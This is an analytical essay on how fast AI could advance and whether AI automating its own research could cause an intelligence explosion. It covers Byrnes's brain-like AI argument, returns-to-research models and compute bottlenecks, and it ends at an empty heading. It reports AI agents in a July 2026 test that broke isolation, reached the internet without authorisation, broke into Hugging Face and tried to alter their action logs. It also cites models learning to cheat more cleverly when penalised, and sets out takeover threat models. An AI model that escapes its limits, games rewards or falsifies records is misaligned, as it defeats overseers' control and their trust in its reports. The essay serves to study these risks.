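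These estimates all assume that somebody has the right software. Like Moravec's forecast, they also leave out the compute needed for training. Thirty years is about a billion seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain would use 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and Carlsmith's main range gives 10²² to 10²⁶. Even the top of this range is below the compute used to train Grok 4. Developers therefore probably have enough compute to reproduce 30 years of human learning, if they know how the brain learns.

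Finding the right algorithm could take much more computation than running it. A baby's brain comes with a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and the computation in that process is Cotra's highest anchor. Researchers shouldn't need nearly that much, because natural selection relies on random mutation and cannot plan ahead. But they may need many large trials, especially if the new method only outperforms older ones at scale. If so, the world could have plenty of hardware to run the algorithm and still take decades to find it.

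### Byrnes and the brain in a basement

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the most extreme version of this argument. He expects a small group to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field, with very little compute and almost no warning. A very sudden rise from modest AI to superintelligence is nicknamed "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which criticises Yudkowsky's version of the idea, describes a rise from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours. Byrnes allows more time than that.

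Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they run more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people used that one design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets, and Byrnes expects one AI design to be able to learn new work in the same way.

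He guesses that such a system could be trained, and could match a human at human speed, on roughly one consumer gaming chip. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²², near the bottom of the range for a human upbringing. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40 percent of peak speed, ten H100s would take about two months to do that much computation, so his figures are only roughly consistent. He does not defend the estimate in the essay, and he bases it heavily on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

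Byrnes also expects that once a brain-like system does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further research will be enough to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, in which the same advance takes millions of person-years. Language models became useful early because they could imitate human text. Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would have to learn almost from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so its developers would have to solve most of the hard problems before it did anything impressive. After that, they could add neurons, speed it up or copy it. He expects the system to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years, and possibly in a single training run.

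Byrnes also does not think that AI needs to improve itself for this to happen. Yudkowsky has put much more emphasis on AI doing AI research. Byrnes replies that a system able to do such research very well would be competent at everything else too, so the dangerous step would already have happened.

### Would the jump really be sudden?

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a weaker version of the new algorithm would come first. Developers would run it on huge clusters to make up for its inefficiency, and might combine it with language models. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research with a much bigger machine more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. That would give the world some warning, and compute would still matter during the transition.

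He also doubts that a simple core means a short project. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, he says, but researchers needed many years to develop them. Programs for chess and Go also took years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

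Another commenter argued from evolution that engineers should be able to build useful but incomplete versions of the brain's algorithm. Natural selection keeps changes that help at the time, so the algorithm was probably built from many innovations that were each useful. Someone replied that engineers may add the parts in a different order. Steam engines developed through a series of simpler machines, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

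Byrnes accepts that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. He argues that the early versions will fall short of existing language models, so few people will pay attention to them. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and brain-like AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replies that this analogy implies something quite different from a brain in a basement. On his reading, language models would automate much human work first, and brain-like AI would then overtake them over a year or two, using vast computing resources.

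I find no direct test of these claims in the record of any existing system, because nobody has built a brain-like AI.

Greenblatt's version depends less on luck, though, because developers with large clusters have strong reasons to try a promising method while it still needs a lot of compute. The jump would catch everyone unprepared only if early versions looked useless even to people who could run them at enormous scale.

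A sudden jump might also be a long way off. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. Setting aside the success of language models, the reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years. Byrnes himself says "probably 5 to 25 years" and puts little weight on the numbers. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, though he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. The brain shows that an efficient algorithm is possible, but it was equally good evidence of that in 1950, so it doesn't help predict when researchers will find one.

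### Many small gains or one large one

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Yudkowsky later summarised what he took to be Hanson's position, noting that Hanson had not confirmed the summary.

In that account, progress comes from a great many contributors, and no single AI system adds more than a tiny fraction of it. Successful techniques spread, and AI systems become similar enough to exchange improvements. A developer who finds a better method usually earns more by selling it widely than by keeping it secret, and those who fall behind can catch up cheaply. Change could still be extremely fast. Hanson predicted that the world economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year, but the growth would be spread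 across the whole economy.

Yudkowsky replied that improvements do not always spread. China can grow faster than Australia because it can import knowledge that others have produced, but chimpanzees could not import the genetic changes that improved human brains, so they fell further behind. An AI project might pull ahead in the same way if it kept its methods secret, or if its design were too unusual for rivals to copy its improvements. If the gains were large enough, even a seven-day lead could be decisive, because the leading system could shut down its competitors before they caught up.

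Yudkowsky also thought that human civilisation was a weaker competitor than its size suggests. By a crude count, seven billion brains might perform 10²⁶ operations a second, but most people do not do research, and those who do spend years learning what others already know. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who voted on their moves, though Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example. The chess program Deep Rybka then surpassed Kasparov's level with only 2.8 billion operations a second. Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as humanity applies to AI research.

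Programmers reached that efficiency in chess through decades of gradual improvement, so the example also partly supports Hanson's picture. Language models so far look more like his picture too, since several companies have reached similar levels of ability with broadly similar methods. But there are few leading projects, and they have become more secretive. Neither fact is enough to predict how far a discovery much larger than any recent one would spread before its owner could use it.

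### From a jump to a catastrophe

Yudkowsky said in 2013 that a very fast takeoff was not necessarily bad, because the outcome would depend on the AI's goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his colleague Nate Soares argue that the outcome would be human extinction if the AI were built with anything like current methods. Developers train modern AI systems without designing or understanding their inner workings, so they cannot reliably choose the systems' goals. A superintelligence with goals of its own would have reasons to take resources that humans need, and people could not stop it. Developers would also have to get its goals right the first time, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

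Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on a brain-like algorithm or a hardware overhang. They are much more confident about what superintelligence would lead to than about how or when it arrives, and their conclusion would be the same if developers reached superintelligence by building ever larger data centres. An overhang would make things worse by leaving less time to prepare.

Other parts of Byrnes's case also depend on the overhang. He expects superintelligence to appear before its developers have finished testing, let alone released, the systems that lead up to it. That would be an extreme case of the fast takeoff that worries Davidson, and one AI could then overpower all its competitors. Byrnes also expects that tens of thousands of actors could train such a system once the method was known, so monitoring the largest data centres would help only slightly. In the 2026 interview,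 he put the chance of doom at 90 percent when pressed for a number.

### What large language models have done to the argument

The most capable AI systems have come from large companies with enormous training runs, contrary to the expectation that a small team would build them. According to Byrnes, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano counts Yudkowsky's past expectation of a small group as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement. But Yudkowsky's 2013 paper was less specific about who would develop AI. It mentioned Google and governments as possible developers, and one route it described to an intelligence explosion was someone with money running existing algorithms on unprecedented computing power.

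Byrnes has taken the firmer position that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. In 2025, he observed that they were nowhere near able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. By the time of the interview, in February 2026, AI agents were doing much of the host's programming, and the host cited estimates that they could complete tasks that take people up to 14 hours. Byrnes said that if he had been forced to guess beforehand, he would probably have underestimated how much they could do. He also withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau", and now says only that they will never match the brain in some abilities.

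The ability Byrnes has in mind is building new knowledge on top of new knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years with no new training data. He doubts that they could do anything like what humanity did from much the same starting position, when it invented language, science and a global economy. The models can work with a new idea while it is in their context window, but they do not keep learning from it as a person does. A listener suggested that a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, and developers could train its successor on the results. Byrnes expects the models' mistakes to accumulate. Another listener thought that checking the results with experiments and human reviewers could prevent this.

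Nobody can run the sealed-box experiment, but developers can try the listener's scheme, and its success would be strong evidence against Byrnes. Progress in language models has already made his dismissal of them less plausible. That progress has hardly affected the argument from the brain, because an algorithm that learns with less compute could exist even if the compute-intensive approach also leads to superintelligence. In that case, very powerful AI would already exist when the more efficient algorithm was found, and AI systems might find it. Byrnes doubts that they will, and says he is concerned with what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

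The same progress has also attracted heavy investment in hardware. Five more years at the recent growth rate would multiply the world's AI computing capacity by nearly 400. If a brain-like algorithm does exist, the longer researchers take to find it, the more computing power will be available to run it.

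## The view that AI-written software could run ahead on fixed hardware

Byrnes expects a single discovery to make AI suddenly far more capable. Other writers think a long series of ordinary software improvements could have a similar effect if AI makes the improvements and each one helps it make the next. In principle, this could happen on existing hardware.

### From Good's argument to a feedback loop

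The mathematician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make." Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument implicitly repeats, with each machine building the next.

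Machines that repeatedly design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. If each machine were only slightly better than the last and took longer to design, progress would continue but slow down. Which outcome is more likely depends on how fast AI gets better at research compared with how fast the research gets harder.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make this comparison. (Tom Davidson also built the compute-centric model of takeoff.) They suppose that the stock of chips stays fixed from the day AI can do all the work of AI research. Their argument has four steps:

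1. Developers build AI that can do every task in AI research.
2. They run a very large number of copies on chips they already have, which adds far more research labour than their human staff provide.
3. The copies improve AI software, including training methods, data and the tools around a model.
4. With better software, the same chips can run more copies or more capable ones, and these start the next round.

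*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce could be. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or pieces of text, each day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could do the work of 20 million researchers, though the paper allows that this figure could be about ten times too high or too low. Frontier companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

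The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher needs no more computation to run than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, although later efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed.

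AI can't yet do all of AI research and development on its own. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They also note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers at OpenAI can finish in hours or days.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

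Eth and Davidson illustrate the feedback loop with an imaginary field where progress is measured in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
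| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months needed | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. Progress slows in the first because the workforce grows more slowly than the number of papers required, and speeds up in the second because the workforce grows faster than that number. If the second pattern never stopped, it would produce infinitely many doublings within eight months, which is impossible, so some limit must eventually end it.

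Economists who study innovation use a more general formula:

rate of change of A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, and R is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

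Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Once AI does all the research, better software means more research effort. If R rises in proportion to A, then A can take its place in the formula, apart from a constant:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Dividing λ by β gives a single number, the returns to research:

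r = λ ÷ β

Progress speeds up if r is above 1, slows down if r is below 1, and continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months. If λ is 0.75, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes a little over five weeks. If λ is 0.35, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes about 15 months.

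The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply. Eth and Davidson also work through a case where r is 0.7, ignoring duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. A loop too weak to explode could therefore produce a year of very fast progress. If r were 3 and the first doubling also took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

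Researchers can estimate r from historical data on efficiency and research effort, before AI does any of the research. If human research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. So r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

The doubtful step in the derivation is the assumption that R rises in proportion to A. It holds if A measures how efficiently a model runs, because halving the compute each copy needs allows twice as many copies. But existing estimates of r mostly use training efficiency, and more efficient training gives developers a better model rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues also assume proportionality in this case, and call the assumption potentially questionable. A better model might be worth much more than extra copies, since many mediocre researchers may be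 unable to replace one brilliant one.

### The evidence on r

Most of Eth and Davidson's evidence comes from Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains in several fields with the growth of research in them.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |

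All but one of these are above 1, but the estimates are rough. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of the five, the 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate also measures effort by the number of researchers, though their average quality may have changed. Eth and Davidson add a cruder estimate for algorithms of all kinds, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt." The typical algorithm got 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the American programming workforce grew by about 7 percent a year, which would put r at around 4.

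Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, mainly because the historical figures omit new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They next lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for experiments, which researchers in a software explosion would not have. Because this final range includes 1, they call an explosion "at least decently likely."

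Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, goes through these adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
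| Researchers no longer get larger machines that make new algorithms possible | 1.7 |
| Researchers have used up some of the easier improvements by then | 1.2 |

The final value of r is only slightly above 1, and it depends on several judgements. For example, the first adjustment doubles r because Davidson and Houlden think the extra capability from a training improvement is worth about twice as much as a proportional increase in the number of copies. Without that doubling, the same steps would end at 0.6, and progress would slow down. In an appendix, they leave out capability gains and still get an r between 1 and 2, but they also omit the last three adjustments, all of which reduce r.

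This is some evidence that a software explosion is possible, but we can't confidently conclude from it whether one would happen. The answer also depends on how badly researchers need more computing power for experiments, and this need is the main objection raised by people who expect scarce compute to hold AI back.

### How fast it could go, and where it would stop

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over all research at one company. They assumed that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, so research labour rises 900-fold. Progress would speed up by much less, because the AI systems duplicate some of each other's work and share the same computing power for experiments. With their middle values, faster thinking speeds up software progress 5.5 times and greater numbers speed it up 2.8 times, for a combined speed-up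 of about 15 times. Estimates from five AI researchers they cite imply a speed-up of about 10 times on average. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

From there, simulated progress speeds up or slows down according to r, which they drew from a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They found about a 60 percent chance that software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These years of progress are measured at the recent pace, with software and compute both contributing. For comparison, they note that three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT.

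The 60 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress, so software must improve six times as fast as it does now to fit three years of progress into one. In the range they chose, the initial speed-up is more than sixfold about 60 percent of the time, and large enough to fit ten years of progress into one about 17 percent of the time. Simulated progress often speeds up or slows down afterwards, but the guess about the initial speed-up seems to account for much of the result.

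They also assume that software has a ceiling, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert. They place this ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first AI that can automate all AI research, and r falls steadily to 0 as software approaches it. In the median case, the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude away, and r starts at 1.2 and reaches 1 after about two of them. Progress continues after that but slows.

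Estimates of how far software efficiency could improve are largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden assume that developers will train the first fully automated researcher with 10²⁸ FLOP, whereas a person learns from childhood to expertise with perhaps 10²⁴. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency by about four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for ways to learn better than a human brain does. For example, a person takes in relatively little data for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, and much of that data has nothing to do with AI research. The largest gain in training efficiency that they cite from Epoch AI is only a factor of 100, over three years.

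Training time could also slow the loop. A new frontier model takes about three months to train, so AI researchers with a better design would still have to wait for the next model. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rises 30-fold, they could finish training in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden accounted for the gains used this way, their results hardly changed. But they assumed that training times could keep shrinking as progress sped up, which a sceptic would question. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would matter.

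Chan and colleagues illustrate the same feedback loop more dramatically. Using newer estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, they calculate that progress could become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume no initial speed-up, which is cautious, but they also leave out any ceiling or shortage of compute. Eth and Davidson are among the paper's authors, so it does not independently confirm their work.

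### Software, chip design and chip factories

If the software loop is too weak, AI could still accelerate its own development by improving the supply of chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops and gives rough odds that each could sustain accelerating progress by itself.

| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible increase in effective compute |
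|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | about 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to update factories and make new chips | about 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, using energy available on Earth |

The feedback loops that are more likely to sustain themselves are also slower. Each doubling of research effort on chips has produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, but a better design is no use until a factory can make it. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, so growth could sustain itself even with little new invention, though AI would first have to automate mining, transport and construction.

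AI will probably automate software research before chip design and manufacturing, because software research happens entirely on computers and AI companies have plenty of data about how their own staff do it. The feedback loops from automating each area could also add to each other. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly. Software progress then slows, and AI-designed chips and automated factories bring later, more gradual growth.

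These differences also affect who would gain power. A software explosion would most likely begin in the United States and benefit the few companies that own the best algorithms and large numbers of chips. If AI also had to improve chips, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have more influence. Expanding factories would spread power further, and might favour China and the Gulf states, which have a strong industrial base and looser regulation.

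Only the software loop could run to completion without new chips. If it is strong enough, AI capability might rise suddenly even after chip production stopped completely.

### From speed to catastrophe

The acceleration could bring medical cures years sooner, but Chan and colleagues share Davidson's worries about a fast takeoff and explain how it could lead to catastrophe.

People would have less time to test AI systems and correct them. If progress were ten times as fast as today and a developer needed two months to examine a new model and fix the problems it found, AI would advance in that time by as much as it now does in 20 months. The developer would be under pressure to let AI do more of the checking, and its staff could lose the expertise to notice mistakes. A system with harmful goals might then pass those goals on to the successors it helps build.

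One developer could also get far ahead. If its research speeds up tenfold while a rival's doesn't, it makes as much progress in six months as it would in five years at today's pace. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and Chan and colleagues warn that rivals might attack first to prevent this. Within a country, the group that controls the best AI could use it to escape the limits that courts, legislatures and competitors normally impose.

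Institutions may also respond too slowly. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and deliver them to each patient. Legal safeguards can take years to set up, so governments would need to prepare many of them before the acceleration began.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a technique that made ChatGPT possible, said in his Hinton Lectures that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and that people can no longer stop them. He expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking only for himself.

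Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect people to take the fastest possible route, but he considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic government action. He also says that any number is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events to calculate it from. His estimate is conditional on how carelessly people develop AI, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of a takeover given a software explosion.

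Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a long-standing believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. That makes his change of mind about the near future notable, but much of his case concerns what AI systems try to do. He argues that current training produces models that seek high scores, and that some learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, which gives him a reason to expect harmful goals.

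An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about AI goals and safeguards. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. Christiano thinks the incident unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or try to seize full control. It happened without an intelligence explosion, so safeguards can fail at today's pace of AI progress, but how much more often they would fail at ten times that pace is unknown.

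The argument also assumes that AI that excels at AI research would become powerful in other areas. Software researchers can test many ideas quickly and measure the results, but biologists have to wait for experiments, and engineers may need materials that nobody yet produces. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much.

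For faster AI progress to increase the danger, protective work must also fall behind. Ord notes that self-improvement may advance AI's capabilities too fast for safety research, a company's deliberations or society's understanding to keep up. But if the automated researchers were trustworthy, they could work on safety too, and cybersecurity defenders might move as fast as attackers. A leading developer's advantage could also shrink if its methods spread or someone stole its models.

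Finally, the loop would continue only if people allowed it to. Davidson and Houlden's simulations include no pauses for humans to understand what the AI has built, check its safety or assess legal risks. Competition might discourage developers from pausing, but they could still choose to, and governments could require it. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the means to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP examined their case and found evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but found that much less is known about how far automation would accelerate AI or what risks would follow.

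## The view that scarce compute and diminishing returns will hold AI back

IFP found little evidence on how far automation would accelerate AI research. Some economists and technologists expect the speedup to fall well short of an explosion, even if AI becomes very good at research. In their view, automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and each improvement would be harder to find than the last. To go faster, developers would need more chips, electricity, money and data, all of which take time to get. AI would then improve gradually, and people would have more time to respond.

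### Experiments as a bottleneck

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they test it, which takes compute. A company with a million automated researchers and no additional chips could plan its experiments better and waste less compute, but past a certain point it could not run many more experiments. If each new idea also took more experiments to find than the last, progress would slow down.

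Economists describe such limits with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. It combines two inputs, here research labour (L) and experimental compute (K), into a single amount of research effort (R):

R = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The halves give the two inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, and the scarcer of two complements becomes a bottleneck.

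Suppose that K, L and R all equal 1 today, and that labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and effort rises to 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and effort approaches 2. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, and effort rises to (½ + ½ × √10)², or about 4.3, and continues to rise without limit as labour grows.

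| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | no ceiling |

The 900-fold column uses the increase in labour from Davidson and Houlden's simulation, without their allowance for duplicated work. The ceilings also depend on the weights. If compute had a weight of a tenth instead of a half, an elasticity of 0.5 would cap the rise in effort at tenfold.

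In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson sets out this version of the objection and then replies to it. Epoch AI had used an elasticity of 0.7, taken from a study of American manufacturing. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would make software progress only five or six times as fast as today. Estimates from across the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap progress at roughly 2 to 100 times today's speed.

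A low elasticity (σ) would also change the test for a software explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a formula in which progress on fixed hardware accelerates if σ and the returns to research, r, are both above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, r, before any adjustment for fixed compute, has to exceed 2 because only one input is growing. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates indefinitely only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that improvements get easier, since human researchers could then start an explosion without any help from AI.

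### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, so they could estimate σ from how far the companies shifted towards compute. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

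As models grow, researchers may need larger trials to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted experiments instead of operations, dividing each company's experimental compute by its training compute to get the number of trials it could run at the scale of its largest models. This gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The elasticity cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more frontier-scale experiments.

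An invented example shows why the answer depends on whether compute is counted in operations or trials. Suppose the price of an operation falls tenfold, the size of a frontier training run grows a thousandfold, and researchers' pay stays the same. A frontier-scale trial now costs a hundred times as much. Suppose also that the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. The company is buying more of something that has become cheap and using it in place of people if compute is counted in operations, but if it is counted in trials, the company is spending more on something that has become expensive, presumably because people cannot replace it.

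The baseline estimate uses somewhat better data. But adding training compute to the regression completely changed the result, which should not have happened if the baseline model were correct.

Both estimates rely on a lot of guesswork. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu started from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year. That ratio is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs accounted for under a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending that year, unless "training" in the press report covers much more than final runs. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

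If the assumed ratio was wrong but the true ratio was constant, the estimates of σ would not change. If the true ratio varied, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-experiment estimate "could be badly wrong." By holding the ratio constant, they in effect assume that the number of frontier-scale trials never changed. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression, and the estimate of σ comes only from changes in headcount. The two estimates differ so much that they are better evidence that the choice of unit matters than of the true value of σ.

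### Davidson's replies

Davidson argues that a software explosion would increase the supply of experiments as well as labour. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that researchers need experiments close to the scale of the largest models, and that efficiency gains do not allow more of these. But over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments at the end of the decade than at the start, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

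This is good evidence that researchers can learn from trials much smaller than a frontier run, but weaker evidence that they could manage without any growth in compute, because their trials also got larger in absolute terms throughout the decade.

Automated researchers could also think harder about which experiments to run, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. These are informed guesses about what abundant labour could do, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

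He also thinks economists' estimates of σ are a poor guide to AI research. In a typical study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also cover only increases in the number of workers, whereas AIs doing research could become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company, instead of the typical one.

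Elasticity estimates tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work to use whatever is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI might do this in days or weeks. Developers may also need only one route to progress that uses little compute, such as better tools around a model or better training data, whereas in the formula a shortage of either input holds back all progress.

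Davidson's report with Eth assumed an elasticity of 1. He now thinks that is probably a bit too high and favours a range of about 0.83 to 1. He argues that the difference hardly matters early in an explosion and becomes large only after labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But the difference is already considerable with 900 times the labour, where the formula gives a tenfold increase in effort at 0.83 and a thirtyfold increase at 1. He puts the chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

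Scale-dependent algorithms, which work better at larger scales, are another reason for doubt. Developers with a fixed stock of chips could not keep scaling up to benefit from them, so past efficiency gains may overstate what those developers could achieve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

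### The time between generations

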